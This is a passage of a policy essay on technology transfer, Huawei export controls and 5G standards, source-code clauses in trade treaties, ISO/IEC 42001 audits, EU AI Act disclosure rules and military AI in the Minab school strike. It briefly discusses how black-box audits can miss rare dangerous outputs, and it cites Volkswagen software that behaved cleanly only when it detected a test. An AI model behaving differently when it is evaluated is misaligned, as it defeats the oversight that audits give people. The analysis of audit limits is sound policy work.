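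Middle-income countries also have fewer researchers per capita than high-income countries. UNCTAD reports 812 per million people in middle-income countries in 2018 and 4,671 in high-income countries in 2019. China had 1,585 in 2020, and Colombia had 88 in 2017.

Countries with skilled people have found ways around a refusal to share technology. A 2011 study of China's solar industry by Arnaud de la Tour, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière found that firms got their technology mainly by buying production lines from Western equipment makers and hiring people who had studied or worked abroad. The founder of Suntech, for a time the world's largest maker of solar panels, had trained in Australia. In wind power, the leading manufacturers were reluctant to license possible competitors. Joanna Lewis showed that Goldwind in China and Suzlon in India turned instead to smaller European firms, which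 had less to lose from new competition. Goldwind later bought one of the German firms that had designed its turbines. India had more difficulty buying ozone-safe refrigerant technology in the 1990s because only a few companies had it.

These firms already had engineers who could judge a design, customers at home and a government that wanted the industry, so a Chinese firm in 2005 could look for another seller if one refused. Most firms in Malawi could not have used a production line even if someone had given them one.

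### Which barrier matters for which technology

Patents matter most for medicines whose chemistry a capable laboratory can reproduce. In 2007, for example, Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz, an HIV drug made by Merck. Brazil had been paying $1.59 a dose, and the licence let it buy Indian generics at once for about 45 cents. Its own state laboratory did not produce the drug until 2009, partly because the patent did not contain enough detail. For a country with no drug industry, removing the patent helps only if a manufacturer elsewhere is free to make the drug.

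Patents are a smaller obstacle for most solar and wind technology. Jee, Hötte and colleagues (2024), in *Making intellectual property rights work for climate technology transfer and innovation*, reviewed the research and interviewed 20 intellectual property experts in Bangladesh, Kenya, India and South Africa. They concluded that patents had little effect either way on whether these countries got climate technology, and found no clear case for or against a TRIPS waiver. Many of the relevant patents have expired, and buyers can often choose between competing designs. According to WIPO's history of clean energy, solar panels took more than half a century to win a noticeable share of the market. Patents last about twenty years, so the early ones had expired by then. Whether a country gets the technology depends on factories, demand, finance and trained staff, and Jee and colleagues favour cutting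 tariffs and local installation costs over weakening patents.

Twenty interviews cannot settle the question, particularly as people who have never tried to license a technology will seldom report that a patent stopped them. Jee and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on the risk of infringement is lacking. They see more reason to worry about newer technologies, such as synthetic fuels, clean aviation and new crops. To adapt to a hotter climate, many poor countries need flood defences and simple, easily repaired equipment. Patents seldom cover these, and foreign companies have little reason to develop them. For this kind of technology, interviewees favoured trademarks, which help small local firms vouch for their quality, and utility models, a cheaper and shorter form of patent for modest inventions.

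Developing countries have still fallen behind in selling green technology. Their exports grew from $57 billion in 2018 to about $75 billion in 2021, while developed countries' exports rose from around $60 billion to over $156 billion, according to UNCTAD. Its secretary-general, Rebeca Grynspan, attributes the danger of falling behind to a lack of policy attention and investment in skills.

Secrecy matters most where a product is easy to describe and hard to make well, as with RNA vaccines and advanced chips. Batteries are now in this group too. The main patents on lithium iron phosphate, a battery material developed at a Texas university in the 1990s, had expired by about 2022. While the patents lasted, Chinese firms could use the chemistry without paying as long as they sold only in China, and they spent those years learning to make the material cheaply. A Kenyan firm would now need no patent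 licence for the basic material, but it would still have to learn the manufacturing process, whose export China now restricts.

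## Does restricting technology give a country more say over standards?

Withholding a manufacturing process can slow a rival's factories for years. Supporters of national control expect it to weaken the rival in standards committees as well. The best test of that expectation began on 16 May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. At the time, engineers from Huawei and from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel were writing the 5G standard together in 3GPP, and one of its working groups was meeting in Reno, Nevada, that week. Neither side left, but over the next five years the American government issued four successive exemptions so that its companies could keep talking to Huawei and other listed firms.

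### How an export ban reached the committee room

Under American law, an engineer who explains a controlled method to a foreign company has exported it, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Most everyday know-how needs no licence, but once Huawei was on the Entity List, American companies needed one to give it almost anything, and the Bureau of Industry and Security refused applications by default.

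Published information is exempt from export controls. 3GPP posts its members' written proposals on a public server, so a company could argue that these are already published. But committees seldom adopt a proposal based on the document alone. Suppose an American engineer proposes a new way for phones to recover data lost in a weak signal, and a Huawei engineer objects that it fails on fast trains. To answer him, she may have to explain the assumptions behind her simulation, show unpublished test results and share some code. Then the two of them and engineers from several other companies have to agree on the wording. A company lawyer who can't tell which parts of that conversation need a licence will probably advise her to keep quiet, leaving nobody to defend her proposal.

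American law did not stop Huawei from explaining its own methods to anyone. A year after the listing, ITIF's *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations* complained that the limits on sharing proposals hurt American firms and did nothing to Huawei. ITIF, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, favoured confronting China over trade, but pointed out that Huawei attended so many standards meetings that American firms could not avoid it. In the confusion, other bodies also restricted Huawei. Within two weeks of the listing, the Wi-Fi Alliance had limited its participation and the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, had barred its staff from reviewing papers. Both soon reversed their decisions.

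### Four exemptions in five years

BIS issued a temporary exemption six days after the listing. It replaced this with a regulation in June 2020 and widened the regulation twice.

| Date | Whom American firms could share with | What they could share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Whatever the development of 5G standards in a recognised body required |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its 114 listed foreign affiliates | Low-level technology, for any standard written in a body that met an official definition |
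| September 2022 | Organisations listed under the Entity List's main provision | Low-level technology and software, plus some encryption, if the group intended to publish the standard |
| July 2024 | Anyone | The same items, now also for work on standards already published |

"Low-level" means technology that is not on the Commerce Department's control list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. An engineer sharing anything more sensitive in a standards meeting must still follow the ordinary export rules.

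The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) justified its exemption for standards work on the grounds that American companies needed to take part in standards bodies for their proposals to be fully considered. But companies had to judge whether each group they attended met the official definition, and BIS kept adding to the Entity List. After June 2020 it listed more than 400 organisations under provisions that the exemption did not cover, even after BIS widened it in 2022. If one of these organisations belonged to a committee, American companies could face the same legal difficulties there as Huawei's membership had caused them in 3GPP in 2019.

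In explaining its July 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) conceded most of its critics' points. It accepted that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation warned BIS that its own lawyers would probably keep it away from any meeting that a listed company might attend. Others worried that excluded companies would keep quiet about security flaws they had found. BIS concluded that the security threat from losing influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. BIS relied partly on nine sets of comments from interested parties, but an agency has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules.

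The O-RAN Alliance shows how easily the ban could hurt the wrong companies. The alliance writes specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from several suppliers, and American officials promoted this approach as an alternative to Huawei. Lee-Makiyama and Baker report in *US Sanctions Against Chinese 5G* that 44 of its 237 members were Chinese, three of them on the Entity List. Its founders, including the state-owned China Mobile, had special rights and kept drafts confidential, so the alliance did not fit the official definition of a standards body. In 2021 the Finnish company Nokia suspended its work there for fear of breaking American sanctions, and it returned after the alliance changed its rules.

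### Who gained influence

Influence in a standards committee is hard to measure. ITIF (2021) counted the patents that companies declared essential to 5G, the proposals they submitted and the leadership posts they held. All three can mislead, because companies declare their own patents essential and most of these claims go unchecked, a firm can submit dozens of trivial proposals, and a chair is supposed to be neutral. ITIF found that its figures gave no cause for panic about China, and warned that government coordination of standards strategy could split standards that ought to be global.

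Researchers who studied the Huawei sanctions in one influential standards body found that they had backfired, because American firms lost influence over standards relative to Huawei. No company has all the knowledge a mobile network needs, and nobody knows at the outset which of several designs will win, so companies gain influence by persuading others and adjusting to their objections. The sanctions' limits on disclosure made both harder.

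The loss was greater for American firms whose technology closely complemented Huawei's. A maker of phone chips, for example, learns a great deal from a maker of base stations, because the two products have to work together. The loss was also greater early in the writing of a standard, when the main choices are still open, and for firms proposing frontier inventions, which many other companies have to test before trusting. Governments most want their firms to lead in these situations.

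American firms could lose ground to Huawei without doing any worse. If American firms and Huawei each got 40 proposals adopted one year, and the next year the Americans got 40 and Huawei 60, the Americans' loss would be only relative. That would still matter to officials who want as large a lead as possible, but it would be weaker evidence that silence in meetings caused the loss. The pandemic is another possible cause, because 3GPP moved its meetings online in early 2020 and everyone lost the informal conversations outside the sessions. But it does not easily explain why the firms with most to gain from talking to Huawei lost the most.

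Some of the influence went to companies on neither side. In *Who steps into the void?*, Qingqing Chen followed the proposals of 67 other active companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP. Chen found that a company became more influential if it had the technical ability to replace Huawei or the American firms. For example, a base station maker from a third country could work with American chip designers who could no longer work with Huawei. The gain was larger if the other engineers already knew the company well. Companies also gained by passing information between the two groups, though less so when Huawei's technology and the Americans' were similar, presumably because each side then needed less explanation of the other's work. Supporters of national control might not mind if influence passed to Nokia or Samsung, but these companies have their own patents to promote.

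Chinese influence on standards was already growing before the sanctions. Klotz (2023) collected almost 50,000 contributions to the ITU from 2000 to 2022 for *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* and found that Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese operators stood out in several areas, including future networks and cloud computing. In February 2021, an official of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese participation had kept growing through the years of tension (*5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*). The German Marshall Fund (2026) described China's role in standards organisations as still growing, and added that the United States, Japan and Europe had weakened their joint position through different approaches to regulation, which are unrelated to Huawei.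 There is very little evidence that the sanctions slowed the growth of Chinese influence.

### What Huawei lost

The sanctions did serious damage to Huawei outside the standards committees. In 2020 BIS extended them to foreign-made chips produced with American equipment or software, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. According to ITIF's *Backfire*, Huawei's share of the world smartphone market fell from 20% in 2019 to almost zero and had recovered only to 4% by December 2024. Its chip design arm's share of the smartphone chip market fell from 16% in 2020 to nothing in 2022, then returned to 4% in early 2025. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?* (Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, 2026) confirms that the sanctions reduced Huawei's profits, even though it sold its Honor phone brand to limit the losses. It also finds that European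 shoppers were considerably worse off, while Americans, who had bought few Huawei phones, were hardly affected. A government can apparently pass much of the cost of its sanctions on to consumers in other countries, including some whose governments it hopes will vote with it on standards.

However, Huawei's influence over 5G comes mainly from its network business, which suffered far less. ITIF estimates that Huawei had 29% of the world telecoms equipment market in early 2018 and 31% in 2024. Base stations need fewer chips than phones and stay in production for longer, and Lee-Makiyama and Baker note that Huawei was building about 60% of China's 5G network. Its share of radio equipment sales outside China fell from 23% in 2019 to 19% in the first half of 2021, and ZTE, a state-owned rival that was not on the Entity List, gained much of that business. Nokia and Ericsson lost business in China,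 where foreign suppliers' share of China Mobile's main 5G contracts fell from 11% in 2019 to 6% in 2021. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Huawei raised its research spending faster than any other large technology company, so it could still afford to send engineers to standards meetings.

Defenders of the sanctions can fairly reply that nobody imposed them to win votes in 3GPP, so lost influence there does not make the whole policy a failure. The official ground for the listing was that Huawei had evaded American sanctions on Iran, and the later restrictions aimed at its supply of chips. But American officials did worry about standards. In March 2018 the committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks objected to a bid for Qualcomm by Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, because it feared that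 a weakened Qualcomm would leave China to dominate 5G standards. President Trump blocked the deal a week later. Greenbaum (2018) complained that the committee had not explained how China could take over the standards process or use that power to harm American security. If the worry was justified, the ban made the problem worse a year later by silencing Qualcomm's engineers. The Hudson Institute's *Can We Avoid Collateral Damage in the 5G Battle with China?*, which accuses Huawei of compromising security and privacy, also says that the controls weakened American firms in standards bodies.

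The damage to cooperation in research is less clear. Koski (2026), in *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, examined 106,117 applications for 5G patents that 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8.5% listed inventors in both the United States and China. Koski built a measure from how much each company relied on such mixed teams in 2010 and 2011 and how quickly these teams became rarer among companies outside the sample. A typical increase in this measure lowered the chance that an application listed inventors in both countries by 2.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the average. The decline was most consistent among Chinese companies, while American companies showed no significant change.

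The two studies look at different kinds of cooperation, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that American firms suffered most in the committees. Companies from the two sides jointly owned at most 2% of the patents in any year. Most mixed teams work inside one multinational company with laboratories in several countries, where the Huawei listing matters little. Koski's method also can't separate the effect of the listing from that of other controls or of growing distrust, and the largest effects appeared between 2020 and 2022, when travel was difficult for everyone.

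### What a patent in a standard is worth

Companies fight over standards partly because a company earns royalties from every competitor when its patented method becomes part of a standard. Suppose again that the fair total royalty for all the essential patents in a standard is 8% of a phone's price. Company A owns 10% of the patents and sells $10 billion of phones a year, while company B owns 2% and sells $20 billion. B owes A 0.8% of its sales, or $160 million, and A owes B 0.16%, or $16 million, so B pays A a net $144 million a year. If the standards committee had rejected A's methods, A would receive nothing from B and might still owe the $16 million.

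Licence income does not closely track the number of patents a company holds. Huawei has declared more 5G patents than any other company, yet it earned about $560 million from licences in 2022, against about $6.4 billion for Qualcomm, which started collecting much earlier. But sanctions do not stop a company from seeking payment for its patents. In June 2019, a month after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, Huawei asked the American operator Verizon to pay more than $1 billion for the use of over 230 patents, although the big American operators had avoided its equipment for years. The two companies settled in 2021.

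Patents also give their owners power over competitors. When European engineers wrote GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, most companies believed they had a gentleman's agreement about patents. *Exploring the Complicated Relationship Between Patents and Standards* (2021) recounts that Motorola still patented heavily during the work, then licensed mainly to companies with valuable patents to offer in exchange, which helped keep Japanese manufacturers out of the early market. *From 2G TO 3G* quotes a complaint that excessive royalties kept many companies out of GSM altogether, but the complaint comes from a group that was promoting its own licensing scheme.

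In the late 1990s Qualcomm refused to license its patents for the European 3G design unless the standards committees made it more compatible with Qualcomm's own system. *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* describes how this became a trade dispute, with the US Senate passing a resolution in September 1998 that called for a harmonised standard. Qualcomm and Ericsson settled the following year, and the ITU accepted both designs as part of its 3G family. An American company had gained more say by withholding technology. It succeeded because the committees already wanted the method and knew how it worked, and Qualcomm could license its patents at any time. American engineers under the Huawei ban could not make a similar offer, because only their government could lift the restriction.

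### Courts that fine people for suing abroad

Patents are national, but a promise to license on FRAND terms applies everywhere, so judges in several countries claim the power to set a worldwide royalty. Patent owners and phone makers each look for courts that set rates in their favor. In August 2020 a court in Düsseldorf banned Huawei from selling certain phones in Germany for infringing a patent owned by Conversant, a licensing company. The next day China's Supreme People's Court ordered Conversant not to enforce the ban until the Chinese case was over, or be fined 1 million yuan (about $145,000) a day. The royalty in Conversant's German terms was about eighteen times what a court in Nanjing had considered fair. Courts in Wuhan and Shenzhen issued several more of these orders, known as anti-suit injunctions, that year.

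The European Union complained to the WTO in February 2022 that the orders formed a policy of pressing European companies to accept Chinese royalty rates. It argued that a patent is worth little if its owner cannot enforce it. China denied having such a policy. A WTO panel found in April 2025 that the policy existed but mostly sided with China, reasoning that TRIPS obliged a country only to protect patents within its own territory. The EU appealed to arbitrators under a substitute process that both sides had joined, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019.

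In July 2025 the arbitrators overturned the panel's main finding. They held that WTO members must carry out TRIPS without frustrating other members' protection of the same rights, and that the Chinese policy frustrated patent owners' rights to exclude infringers and negotiate licences. They gave China 90 days to comply. The ruling did not settle a separate EU case over Chinese courts that set worldwide licence rates without the consent of both sides.

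The ruling protects patent owners of any nationality, and Chinese companies own more and more patents. In December 2024 Huawei asked judges in Munich to stop the American router maker Netgear from seeking an anti-suit injunction in the United States, and the judges agreed. A company that gains influence in standards committees needs foreign courts to respect its patents, so China's interests in this dispute may well shift as its firms collect more royalties.

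### From mobile phones to standards for conduct

Much of this depends on features of telecoms standards that standards for responsible conduct lack. Nobody collects a royalty when a company adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, because a requirement to assess risks and assign responsibilities can hardly be patented. Companies join the committees that write these standards for other reasons, for example to make the standard match what they already do. No participant can threaten to withhold a licence as Qualcomm did, and export bans matter less when participants are discussing audits rather than unpublished simulations. Restrictions on hardware, such as the November 2026 rule on remote use of chips, hardly affect what people may say in a meeting about risk management.

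Sanctions may have little effect on who leads a standards committee. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, for example, first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its chairman was Wael Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, and the American National Standards Institute ran its secretariat. Diab remained chairman after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and the committee published the standard in 2023.

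Governments also have a larger part in the ITU than in the company-led groups that write 5G specifications. *Promoting 5G and Future Technology Development by Supporting Global Standards*, by an American law firm, points out that those groups do not decide policy questions such as surveillance. Governments can raise such questions in the ITU. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies were dominating the ITU's work on facial recognition, and EU Cyber Direct's *The geopolitics of standardisation* cites the report as a sign of how far geopolitics had entered the subject. One of those companies was Dahua, a camera maker that the United States had put on the Entity List two months earlier. The listing stopped Dahua from buying American parts without a licence, but the company could still propose standards as long as China and the ITU let it.

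A government can try to reduce a foreign company's influence over conduct by choosing who writes the rules, without withholding any technology. Ruhlig (2023) describes how the European Commission did this in 2022, when it needed a cybersecurity standard. The Commission would normally have asked ETSI, the European telecoms institute, where non-European firms including Huawei are strong. Instead it asked two other European bodies, in which national standards organisations cast the votes. Ruhlig infers that the Commission was worried about foreign influence. By going elsewhere, it also gave up some of the expertise in ETSI's committee.

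American policy is still based on the assumption that control of technology brings control of rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan's proposal to export complete AI systems to allies also covers standards. Buyers may well adopt the technical standards, since the equipment will not work without them. They have much less need to adopt American rules on privacy or human oversight, and the telecoms studies contain no evidence that they would.

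The 3GPP results probably carry over best to safety tests for the most advanced AI. A committee developing a reliable test of whether a model can help someone break into a power grid is at an early stage of work on a frontier method, which many laboratories would have to try before trusting. American firms lost the most ground to Huawei under those conditions. The July 2024 exemption might not help, because it covers only low-level technology, and the details that make such a test convincing may be the ones companies and governments most want to keep secret.

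## Can rules for responsible technology be written and checked when the technology is secret?

A committee that wants a convincing safety test for an advanced AI model needs details that companies and governments would rather keep secret. The same conflict arises wherever people try to hold innovators responsible. The people a technology affects need to know something about it before they can challenge its owner, but the owner fears that rivals or enemies will learn the same things.

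Von Schomberg recalls nuclear contracts that were closed to citizens on intellectual property grounds. Independent risk analysis became a profession only at the end of the 1960s, and those in charge did not acknowledge until the early 1970s that there was no solution for storing the waste. Publishing the contracts would probably not have exposed that problem much sooner, because reactor contracts deal mainly with prices, guarantees and designs, which hardly anyone outside the industry could have assessed. Critics needed their own experts as well as the documents, and people rarely gain expertise in a technology they are not allowed to study.

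### Why committees write about procedures

Under responsible standardisation, as Wiarda and colleagues understand it, a committee would anticipate what its standard might do. That is difficult when the members cannot examine the technology. A committee writing a battery standard can buy cells and crush them to test them. A comparable test for AI might require a model to refuse 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent. Committee members would have to agree on the requests, including trick phrasings that had worked before, and would need to know what refusal rates the best laboratories achieve. Developers keep much of that secret. Some of the secrecy is sensible, because people could use a list of phrasings that defeat a model's safeguards to misuse the model.

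ISO/IEC 42001 avoids the problem by letting each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and a company may leave out any it can justify as unnecessary. The standard takes this approach partly because ISO has published management standards of this kind since its first quality standard in 1987, the text must work for both hospitals and software companies, and the science of testing AI is young. Secrecy is another reason, because a company can follow a procedure without showing its model to anyone, which makes it easier for competitors to agree on procedures.

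### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A company that wants a certificate decides which of its AI activities to include, then hires a certification firm. The auditors begin with documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessments and the reasons for leaving out any controls. On a second visit they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. If the company corrects any serious failings, it gets a three-year certificate, with a shorter audit in each of the next two years. The auditors do not have to run the model, read its code or look at its training data. Certification works in much the same way in information security, where auditors ask beforehand which records are too sensitive to show them, then judge whether they can audit properly without those records.

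Suppose two banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each has 50,000 creditworthy applicants a year. One bank sets its limit for wrongly refusing them at 2%, and the other at 12%. Each tests its system every quarter, records the results and makes corrections when the error rate exceeds its limit. Both can earn a certificate, even though the first may wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year and the second 6,000.

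A customer who sees either certificate can be fairly sure that someone at the bank is responsible for the system, that the bank tests it and that an outsider has looked at the records, but cannot tell which bank has the stricter limit or whether either bank's tests are any good. The certificate is still useful if an applicant sues, because a court will have records to examine, whereas a bank without a management system might not even know its error rate. The EU does not accept the certificate as proof of compliance with its AI Act. European committees are writing a separate standard for that, partly because the act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company weigh those risks against its own objectives.

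### Treaties that protect source code

Trade law may limit governments that want to look beyond procedures. Some governments have required foreign companies to disclose source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer, as a condition of doing business. Trade negotiators responded with clauses that forbid this. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which links Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, both bar governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that governments have since widened the exceptions to these bans.

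| Agreement | What a government may not demand | What it may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, unless it is used in critical infrastructure | Changes to the code to make it comply with the law |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, and any algorithm expressed in it | Code for a "specific" investigation, inspection or court case, if a regulator or court asks |
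| UK–Ukraine, Article 132-P | Source code, and any algorithm embedded in it | Code for an investigation, inspection or court case, if a regulator, court or "designated conformity assessment body" asks |

Under the CPTPP, a government can order a company to change its code but has no express right to read it first. The USMCA gives regulators a narrow right to read it. Because the agreement forbids making access to source code a condition of sale, Canada could not require American companies to show a government laboratory the code of every program that ranks job applicants before its first sale, unless such a routine check counts as a "specific" inspection. If a rejected applicant later complained, a Canadian regulator could demand the code for that case. Canada could not require the seller to show its code to a trade union, either before the sale or after a complaint.

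Jones and colleagues argue that such clauses obstruct the audits that AI regulation will need. They consider the UK–Ukraine wording a clear improvement, because it allows checks before as well as after a product causes harm. But the agreement does not define a "designated conformity assessment body", so it is unclear whether the private auditing firms that Britain expects to rely on would qualify. The wording also does not cover groups representing workers and consumers, or disputes that people settle by mediation or arbitration.

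Sabina Ciofu of techUK, a British trade association, told a UK parliamentary committee that the clause in the UK–Japan agreement adequately protected companies' intellectual property. Firms reasonably fear that code they give to a ministry will reach a local competitor. Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that pass code on in this way have not signed treaties with such clauses, and that a company normally cannot invoke a clause itself. Trade secrets law, which companies can use in court, may therefore protect them better.

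No trade panel seems to have ruled on one of these clauses, so both sides are predicting what a panel would decide. Much would depend on the meaning of "source code", which the treaties do not define. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its trained parameters, and the code that runs it can be quite short. If the term covers only that code, a regulator could demand the parameters and do most of its work without breaking the treaty. Jones and colleagues consider a broader reading possible, in which the term also includes training data and even the interfaces through which outsiders query a model. An auditor might then be unable to do the simplest tests.

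### How much an auditor needs to see

In black-box testing, an auditor can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million. An auditor who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If customers ask 100 million questions a day, they will get about 100 dangerous answers. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can search for inputs that trigger the failure, and one with the developer's test records can read what its staff have already found. According to Jones and colleagues, developers often allow only black-box testing, and a weak audit of that kind can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

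Campaigners against source-code clauses often cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Common Dreams (2019) uses the case to criticise leaked American proposals that Britain's source-code rules should also consider "algorithms and trade secrets". The case only partly supports the campaigners' argument, because researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution in 2014 without seeing any code. They drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, where the software did not detect a test. But Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year before it admitted what the software did, and access to the code could have shortened that delay considerably.

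In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting these clauses in trade talks because it wanted more room to regulate technology, but the Trump administration has taken them up again, including in its agreement with Malaysia. New Zealand also stopped negotiating them, after a tribunal that hears Māori claims found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. Britain and the United States were still negotiating a digital trade agreement in late October 2026. AFTINET's *UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation at risk* reports a warning from the Trade Justice Movement, a British campaign coalition, that similar terms would hinder mandatory AI safety tests and the work of Ofcom, which needs information about platforms' algorithms to enforce online safety law. The warning is based on earlier American agreements because the final terms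 do not exist yet.

Developing countries are also accepting clauses that protect source code from mandatory disclosure. India's agreement with Britain, in force since 15 July 2026, contains one, as George and Kishore (2026) point out in *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*. India avoided binding commitments on data flows in the same chapter, so its negotiators evidently saw source code as the smaller concession.

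### What the EU asks developers to reveal

The EU's AI Act tries to settle the conflict between secrecy and oversight by giving some people more information than others. Since August 2025 it has applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of tasks.

| Who gets the information | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |
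| Companies that build products on the model | What the model can and cannot do, and the technical details they need to use it |
| The European Commission's AI Office and national regulators, on request | Design, training methods, computing power, energy use and test results |
| The AI Office, if documents are not enough or it suspects a serious risk to society | Access to the model itself, which can include its source code |

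The act protects trade secrets at each level. Officials must keep what they learn confidential, and the public summary can be fairly general. In the Commission's template, developers list the websites that supplied the most text or images, roughly the top 10%, and give much less detail about data they bought under licence. A newspaper can therefore find out whether a developer copied a large amount of its work, but a person harmed by a model cannot see the test results and has to trust that the AI Office asked for them. Developers who release a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

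According to Jones and colleagues, the EU had to scale back the AI Act before it became law to stay consistent with source-code clauses in its own trade agreements. Under the final text, national regulators may read the source code of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, only if they need it to assess compliance and have already tried tests and documents without success. This order is reasonable, but a company that wants to delay can do so at both earlier stages.

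Without legal pressure, developers disclose much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they publish about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also made the criteria harder. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Meta got 31, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone could download the parameters of their best-known models. Outsiders can test such a model as much as they like but still not know what data it was trained on. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score 100 by publishing accurate information about a dangerous model.

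### A military declaration without the largest militaries

The AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main international effort to agree on responsible conduct for them is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Diplomats from 85 countries attended the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 countries endorsed its outcome document at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya and Ghana. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

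Support had been broader before. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, counts more than 50 endorsements in 2023, including those of the United States and China, and more than 60 in 2024, when China did not endorse. According to Just Security, China rejected the 2024 text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2026 several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even in a non-binding document. China's delegate did not sign but promised continued openness and exchanges, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

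REAIM's *Pathways to Action* invites states to improve accountability by keeping audit trails throughout a system's life, reporting incidents, making clear who is responsible for each operation, and considering digital forensics and reviews after an attack. The audit trails would stay with the military that made them, and the text does not provide for outside inspectors. Governments would share information about their policies, oversight and methods of legal review, but only "where consistent with national security". They also left out an expert commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, which might have helped countries without their own military AI to judge other countries' systems.

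### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports give at least 123 children. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Spending an hour checking each target that day would have required about 42 people working around the clock. Planners may have checked many of the targets weeks earlier, but outsiders have no way to find out.

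The Pentagon had not released its review of the strike on an Iranian school by 26 November, so the public has to rely on what officials tell reporters. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described the review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm and reliance on Maven had all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, traces these findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review. Both headlines are stronger than the reported findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

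Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Its denial and the leaked findings could both be true if Maven displayed an old record as designed and officers trusted it too readily. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether the software or a person proposed the school as a target, how old the images on the screen were, whether anyone raised a warning and how long the reviewing officer had to decide. The answers should be in military records that the Pentagon has not opened.

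Anthropic's AI model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time of the Minab strike. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that he also said such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Krishan notes that a panel of independent experts had just ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety, while criticising its "questionable military engagements". Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, but auditors could not have learned from its records what Claude did in Minab, because Anthropic did not know either.

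A human decision is reassuring only if the human had the time and information to disagree. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent such harm. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians.

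### Inspectors who keep secrets

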